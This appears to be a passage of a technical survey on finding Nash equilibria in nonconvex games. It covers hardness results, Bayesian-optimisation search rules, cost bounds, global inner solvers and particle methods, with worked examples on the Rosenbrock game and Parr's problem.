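The Rosenbrock game is small enough to trace by hand. Let x and y lie between −2 and 2. From (−2, −2), x rises to 0.0025, where player 1's slope is zero. The method then follows the curve

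y = x² + 0.005 − 0.005/x

up to (1, 1), which is the Nash equilibrium. But if the user defines player 2's variable with the opposite sign, the starting corner becomes (−2, 2). Then x rises only to −1.41, and the curve leads to the false point at x ≈ −0.995. Both runs fulfil the guarantee.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, ask whether players in finite games could follow a rule that always leads to an equilibrium and needs little computation at each step. The players choose probabilities, and each player's cost is linear in its own probabilities, so there are no false stationary points. Some rules always reach an equilibrium, such as one that moves every profile straight towards a fixed equilibrium. But the direction of a single step of this rule determines a line that contains the equilibrium. A program can search that line efficiently,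 so computing the step is as hard as finding the equilibrium.

They also prove that if an easily computed rule had an easily computed measure of progress, PPAD would equal CLS, which most researchers doubt. It is still unknown whether an easily computed rule can exist without such a measure, but they conjecture that such a rule would imply P = PPAD.

Extra assumptions can make the search for stationary points efficient. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) turns a zero-sum game into an ordinary minimisation. It adds a penalty to player 1's cost that is zero exactly where player 2's slope is zero, then runs descent on both players' variables to minimise the total. The method needs on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. It works if the penalised cost keeps the run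 in a bounded region and if, for example, player 2's matrix of second derivatives is never singular where player 2's slope is zero.

That regularity condition allows player 2 to be at a minimum of the function it wants to maximise. In one of their examples, (0, 0) is stationary, and player 2 gets 0 there but could get 12.5 by moving. The method could stop at that point without violating its guarantee.

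### What hardness means for one small game

Hardness theorems describe how worst-case difficulty grows as games get larger, so a particular game with a few variables may be easy. The games in Bernasconi and Castiglioni's proof use at least 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) copies of the variables for each signal in the circuit, and an ε below 10⁻⁴². They chose these numbers to make the proof work, so smaller hard games may well exist, but the theorem does not show that any particular engineering model is hard.

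*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound for zero-sum games in which each player has a single variable between 0 and 1. The task is to find a profile that one step of gradient play, with step size 1, would move by less than ε. For every deterministic method that uses only costs and slopes, the paper constructs a smooth game on which the method needs on the order of 1/√ε evaluations to find such a profile.

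A hundredfold gain in accuracy can therefore take ten times as many evaluations, whereas bisection on one equation in one unknown needs only seven more evaluations for the same gain. Still, 1/√ε is only 1,000 at ε = 10⁻⁶, which is a practical number of evaluations for many models. Kalavasis and colleagues cite another 2026 result, in which the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

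If a run on Parr's problem ends at the corner (10, 15), computational complexity does not explain the failure, because a coarse grid and one local run are enough to find the equilibrium of that game. For a nonconvex game with forty variables, however, a user should not expect any solver to come with a general guarantee of speed. Any such guarantee in a solver's documentation must rest on an assumption such as convexity, a potential or the n-sided condition, and the user has to check whether the game satisfies it.

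## Searching globally with few evaluations

For a nonconvex game with only a few variables, a program can try every profile on a grid if each evaluation is fast. If one run of the model takes an hour, the 961-point grid for Parr's problem would take 40 days. Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer runs. It fits a statistical model of the costs to a few runs, uses it to choose the next run, and then refits it. Between runs, the program can search the predicted costs thoroughly for an equilibrium without running the original model again.

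### Predicting costs from a few runs

The usual statistical model is Gaussian-process regression. It treats a player's unknown cost function as a random draw from a family of functions, usually smooth ones, in which the costs at nearby profiles are strongly correlated and those at distant profiles hardly at all. For any profile x it returns a predicted cost and a variance:

prediction = kᵀK⁻¹f, variance = v − kᵀK⁻¹k.

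Here f lists the costs observed so far, K holds the covariances between the evaluated profiles, k holds the covariances between x and those profiles, and v is the variance at x before any runs. If the costs are noisy, the program adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

Suppose the cost depends on one variable, has mean 0 and variance 1 before any runs, and has covariance exp(−d²/2) between points a distance d apart. One run returns a cost of 2. At a distance of 1 from that run, the covariance is 0.61, so the prediction is 1.21 with a standard deviation of 0.80. At a distance of 3, the prediction is only 0.02, with a standard deviation of almost 1, because the run gives almost no information that far away.

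The user rarely knows how quickly the correlation falls with distance, so the program usually picks the rate that makes the observed costs most probable. This estimate can be badly wrong after only a few runs.

### The probability that a profile is an equilibrium

Picheny and colleagues give two rules for choosing the next run. Both start from a grid of all combinations of the players' preset choices and use a separate statistical model for each player's cost.

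The first rule computes, for each profile x on the grid,

P(x) = Π_i Prob(player i's cost at x is the lowest on its list, with the others fixed).

The program then runs the simulation at the profile with the highest P. To estimate one factor of the product, it can draw many random cost curves from the statistical model and count how often player i's current choice has the lowest cost. These draws don't require running the simulation.

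Local descent stops at the corner (10, 15) of Parr's problem because small changes raise both players' costs. The rule instead compares the corner with all 30 alternatives of each player. Suppose the program has found that player 1's cost at the corner is 145.9, and predicts a cost of 100 at (−4, 15) with a standard deviation of 50. The probability that player 1's cost is lower at (−4, 15) is then about 82%, so P at the corner is at most 18%. If the program later evaluates (−4, 15) and finds that player 1's cost there is 4.0, P at the corner drops to zero.

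This protection depends on accurate predictions. If the model wrongly predicted a cost of 200 at x₁ = −4, with a standard deviation of 20, the calculated probability that −4 is better would be only 0.3%, and the program might never try it.

The protection also depends on the grid. In the Rosenbrock game, suppose player 1's list is −1.8, −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1.4, and player 2's list includes 1. Against y = 1, player 1's lowest cost on the list is 4, at x = −1. The profile (−1, 1) is therefore an equilibrium of the game restricted to the grid, and the rule would correctly report it. But local descent from there leads to the false point at x ≈ −0.995.

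### Reducing uncertainty about the equilibrium

The first rule favours profiles that already look like equilibria, although a run elsewhere might be more informative. The second rule, stepwise uncertainty reduction, chooses the run that should best narrow down where the equilibrium lies:

1. Draw 20 complete sets of cost functions from the statistical model.
2. Find the equilibrium of each simulated game by exhaustive search, and record the players' costs there.
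3. Measure how widely these equilibrium costs vary, using the determinant of their covariance matrix.
4. For each candidate profile, draw 20 possible results of running the simulation there. For each result, update the simulated games, find their equilibria again and recompute the determinant.
5. Run the simulation at the candidate with the smallest average determinant.

Each candidate requires 20 × 20 = 400 equilibrium searches, so a full pass over the 961 profiles requires 384,400. To save time, the program adjusts the existing draws to each possible result instead of making new ones. At the end, it returns the profile with the highest P, because the rule may never select the equilibrium for simulation.

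The determinant measures uncertainty about the players' costs, not about their choices. If two distant profiles give the players the same costs, uncertainty about which one is the equilibrium does not increase the determinant.

The user can fix the number of runs in advance, or stop once either P is close to 1 or the determinant is small. If the game on the grid has no pure equilibrium, P should approach zero everywhere. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) points out that the first rule does not cover equilibria in which players randomise.

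### How strong the evidence is

Each run on Parr's problem began with 6 evaluations. Including these, the probability rule found the equilibrium after 9 or 10 evaluations, and uncertainty reduction found it after 8 to 14. Both succeeded in all five runs, while the fixed-point iteration succeeded in three of five and used 200 to 1,000 evaluations.

The saving in evaluations is convincing for this problem, but the difference in reliability is not. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. If the two methods were equally reliable and eight of their ten runs succeeded, both failures would occur in the fixed-point method's runs about 22% of the time.

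The evaluation counts show when the program found the equilibrium, which may be before a user could recognise it. In the run the paper illustrates, 2 of the 20 simulated equilibria still differed from the true one after 14 added evaluations. The grid also limits the accuracy of the answer. At the grid equilibrium (−4, 15), player 1 has a regret of about 0.46 in the original game.

On a laptop, choosing each evaluation took about 4 seconds with the probability rule and 20 seconds with uncertainty reduction. The slowest search with uncertainty reduction took 160 seconds to choose 8 evaluations. This saves time over a fixed-point run of 200 evaluations only if each evaluation takes more than about 0.9 seconds. In the 16-variable version of the steering game, choosing one evaluation by uncertainty reduction took 82 seconds.

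The grid is harder to manage with more variables. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, say that the simulated games can have at most a few thousand profiles. For a circuit design with five players and eight variables, they started from almost 2 million combinations, kept 1,000 for the simulations and tested 200 as candidates for each new run. Discarding profiles this way can also discard the equilibrium.

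Noise limits the accuracy further. Picheny and colleagues tested uncertainty reduction on the temperature-recovery problem, where two players have eight variables each. They repeated every run five times and averaged the results. All five searches reached a similar estimate within 350 runs, but none had settled after 1,000. They suggest finishing such a search with a fixed-point method.

A simpler approach is to run the fixed-point iteration on the predicted costs. Binois and colleagues warn that this approach never explores regions where the predictions are uncertain, so it can give a poor estimate if the statistical model is wrong.

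### Searching for low regret without a grid

Al-Dujaili and colleagues search the players' full ranges. Their program estimates each player's regret from the predicted costs and runs the simulation at the profile where the largest estimated regret is smallest. In one run out of 20, on average, it instead chooses the profile where the predictions are least certain.

To avoid a global minimisation for every player, the program estimates a player's lowest cost as

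average predicted cost over the player's range − 2.33 · (standard deviation over that range).

The idea comes from the uniform distribution, whose lowest value is √3 standard deviations below its mean. The program subtracts this estimate from the predicted cost at the profile and divides the difference by the standard deviation.

The shortcut can favour a false point even when the predictions are perfect. The table shows the formula's results for the exact costs of the Rosenbrock game, with both variables between −2 and 2.

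| Profile | Estimated regret, scaled | Largest true regret |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the equilibrium | 1.59 | 0 |
| (−1.11, 1.25) | 1.48 | 4.46 |
| (1.12, 1.25) | 1.45 | 0.06 |

The estimate is lowest near the third profile, which is almost an equilibrium. But it is also lower at the second profile, where player 1 could save 4.46, than at the true equilibrium.

On Parr's problem, Al-Dujaili and colleagues gave each method 40 evaluations and repeated the test 25 times. Without noise, their two variants ended with lower regret than both of Picheny and colleagues' rules, which are limited by their grid. With noise, one of the variants was only slightly better than the probability rule. In a simple game with its equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5), the grid rules did better without noise, but they did worse when the equilibrium moved to (0.3, 0.3). Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute this to the new equilibrium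 being off the grid. However, a regular grid of 31 values from 0 to 1 contains 0.3 exactly, so the explanation is doubtful unless the grid was irregular.

In a version with four variables, 120 evaluations and 8 repetitions, the grid rules stopped improving and the new method overtook them. Overall, the paper recommends the grid rules for searches of up to about 25 evaluations.

These results are somewhat optimistic for a real application. The curves show the lowest true regret among the profiles visited, calculated from the known formulas. A user with only a simulation would still have to work out which visited profile was best, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

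### Convergence guarantees and faster approximations

Later methods keep upper and lower bounds on each player's cost instead of a single prediction. Suppose a player's cost at the current profile lies between 3.9 and 4.1, and its cost at some alternative lies between 0 and 8. The player's regret could then be anything from 0 to 4.1. If a run at the alternative narrows the cost there to between 0 and 0.2, the regret is at least 3.7 and the program can reject the current profile.

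*No-Regret Sample-Efficient Bayesian Optimization for Finding Nash Equilibria with Unknown Utilities* (Tay et al., 2023) uses bounds of this kind to prove that its method converges to a pure equilibrium, which earlier Bayesian methods did not guarantee. It also extends the method to equilibria in which players randomise among finitely many choices. *No-Regret Learning of Nash Equilibrium for Black-Box Games via Gaussian Processes* (Han, Zhang and Chen, 2024) proves a rate of convergence for another method.

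*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Nash Equilibria with Black-Box Utilities* (Zhang, Simeone and Poor, 2025) extends the approach to simulations that also have faster, less accurate versions. Its program explores with the version that gives the most information per unit of computation. When exploration stops being worthwhile, the program uses the full simulation to evaluate a promising profile or a promising deviation from it.

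In one of their tests, a full evaluation of a player's cost uses 8 units of the evaluation budget and an approximate one uses 1. The correlation between the two is 0.768 and the noise variance is 0.1. At the start, a full evaluation gives about 1.2 units of information about the true cost and an approximate one gives about 0.38. Per unit of budget, the full evaluation gives 0.15 and the approximate one 0.38, so the program should start with approximate evaluations.

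In tests with ten players and four versions that used 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of budget per evaluation, the method had lower average regret over 50 experiments than the probability rule and a single-version method at every budget. The statistical model in these tests matched how the costs were generated. With a mismatched model, regret rose for all the methods, and the single-version method could do better at budgets below about 400, which is enough for only five full evaluations of all ten players.

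The best results also depend on a threshold for when to stop exploring. The authors chose it for each budget by comparing the outcomes, which a user with one problem and one budget cannot do.

The convergence proof assumes that the user knows a bound on how complicated the cost functions are. *Bayesian Optimization for Non-Cooperative Game-Based Radio Resource Management* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces that bound with an assumption about the probability distribution of the costs. Either way, the program must search each player's alternatives globally within the statistical model. This search needs no new runs, but it is difficult when there are many variables.

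If the game has a potential, the program can model that one function instead of every player's cost. It cannot observe the potential directly, but when one player moves alone, the change in that player's cost equals the change in the potential. *A Bayesian optimization approach to compute the Nash equilibria of potential games* (Aprem and Roberts, 2018) uses these differences as data. When each player has finitely many choices, the paper's method considers every change that a single player could make. For continuous choices, it takes gradient steps on the predicted potential, so it is again a local search that can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium.

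### A global inner solver

Another remedy is to keep the fixed-point iteration but replace its local solver with a global one, so that any fixed point is an equilibrium. When each player has only one variable, the global solver can be a simple scan.

The table shows such a run on Parr's problem from (9, 5), where using a local solver leads to the corner. In each round, the program scans 31 values for each player and moves both players fully to their best responses.

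| Round | Profile | Player 1's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (9, 5) | 9.4 |
| 1 | (10, 15) | 145.9 |
| 2 | (−4, 1) | 184.2 |
| 3 | (3.5, 15) | 169.7 |
| 4 | (−4, 15) | 4.0 |
| 5 | no change | 4.0 |

The run reaches the false corner in round 1 but leaves it in round 2 because the scan finds the lower cost at x₁ = −4. If the program stores its results, round 5 needs no new evaluations and the whole run takes 205, about as many as the shortest fixed-point run with finite differences.

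With 31 values per variable, the scan becomes impractical beyond about two variables per player. A random global solver can replace it, but may miss the best response. Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested one such solver, basin-hopping, which alternates random jumps with local descent. It had the highest regret of all the methods in their three noiseless two-variable tests. But the whole run was limited to 40 evaluations, hardly enough to complete one global search, so the tests are weak evidence of how basin-hopping performs with more evaluations.

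They also describe an older method that nests one random search inside another. The outer search looks for a profile with low regret, and the inner one looks for each player's best response. This method converges in probability, but they consider it impractical when a single run takes nearly an hour.

Even with a global inner solver, the iteration can still cycle or move away from an equilibrium.

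### Particle methods

Chenchene, Huang and Qiu (2023), in *A consensus-based algorithm for non-convex multiplayer games*, give each player a cloud of trial choices, called particles. The method extends an approach that *Consensus-Based Optimization for Saddle Point Problems* (2022) developed for two players with opposite costs. Each step works as follows:

1. Average each player's particles.
2. Compute the cost of each particle with the other players at their averages.
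3. Give each particle the weight exp(−α · cost), where α is a large positive number, and take the weighted average of each player's particles as that player's consensus point.
4. Move every particle towards its player's consensus point, and add random noise proportional to its distance from that point.

In the Rosenbrock game, suppose player 2's average is 1 and player 1 has particles at −1, 0 and 1. Their costs are 4, 101 and 0. With α = 1, the consensus point is 0.96, close to the equilibrium value. If the third particle is at 0.8 instead, its cost is 13 and the consensus point is almost exactly −1. The particles can cross the hill between the two minima, but only if one lands in the narrow interval where player 1's cost is lower than at −1.

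The convergence proof assumes that the game has exactly one equilibrium and that every best response is unique and changes smoothly enough with the other players' choices. It does not require convexity or derivatives. The proof covers the limit of infinitely many particles, and Huang and Warnett (2025) estimated the error for a finite number in a follow-up paper.

The published tests are easier than a real search. In the first, four players have costs with many local minima, but the particles start from a distribution centred within 3 units of the known equilibrium in each variable. In the second, four firms choose outputs of several goods. By the paper's formulas, each firm's cost is convex in its own outputs throughout the region around the particles' starting positions, although the paper calls the game nonconvex.

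The method also needs many evaluations. With 4 players, 40 particles each and 100 steps, the first test takes 16,000 evaluations. One experiment in the second test used 10,000 particles per player and 1,000 steps, for a total of 40 million. The number of particles needed for high accuracy grew exponentially with the number of goods. Particle methods therefore suit fast models with few variables, especially when the cost functions have kinks that make slopes unreliable.

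### Choosing a method

The first question is whether each player's cost is convex in its own variables, because if it is, a global search is unnecessary. Otherwise, the choice of method depends mostly on how long an evaluation takes and how many variables each player has. The limits in the table are rough because they rest on a few small test problems.

| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
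| Convex costs | Relaxed fixed-point iteration or gradient play |
| Known formulas, two or three variables in all | Certified search |
| Evaluations well under a second, one or two variables per player | Full grid or global inner solver |
| Slow evaluations, budget up to about 25 | Probability rule on a grid |
| Slow evaluations, larger budget | Regret-based search or a method with cost bounds |
| A faster version that tracks the full model well | Multi-fidelity search |
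| Fast evaluations, costs with kinks, few variables | Particle method |
| Nonconvex costs, many variables | Local runs from many starts, each followed by a search for better deviations |

When the costs are noisy, the user should include the noise variance in the statistical model and repeat the runs that decide between close candidates. If the search ends with a local method that uses finite differences, that method also needs a step size suited to the noise.

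For a slow nonconvex model with few variables, a mixed procedure uses the strengths of several methods. On Parr's problem it could go as follows:

1. Search globally with the probability rule or uncertainty reduction. In the published runs this took at most 14 evaluations and led to the grid equilibrium, (−4, 15).
2. Refine the result locally. Evaluating player 1's cost at x₁ = −4.5 and −3.5 and fitting a parabola through the three values puts the minimum at x₁ ≈ −3.788, close to the true −3.786. Player 2 stays at its upper limit.
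3. Test the refined profile by scanning 31 values for each player. This takes at most 59 new evaluations, because the program already has three of player 1's values.

The total is at most 75 evaluations, far fewer than in any of the fixed-point runs, and most of them are for the final test. If that test finds a better choice for either player, the program should add the new costs to the statistical model and return to step 1, because the predictions that led to the rejected profile were wrong.
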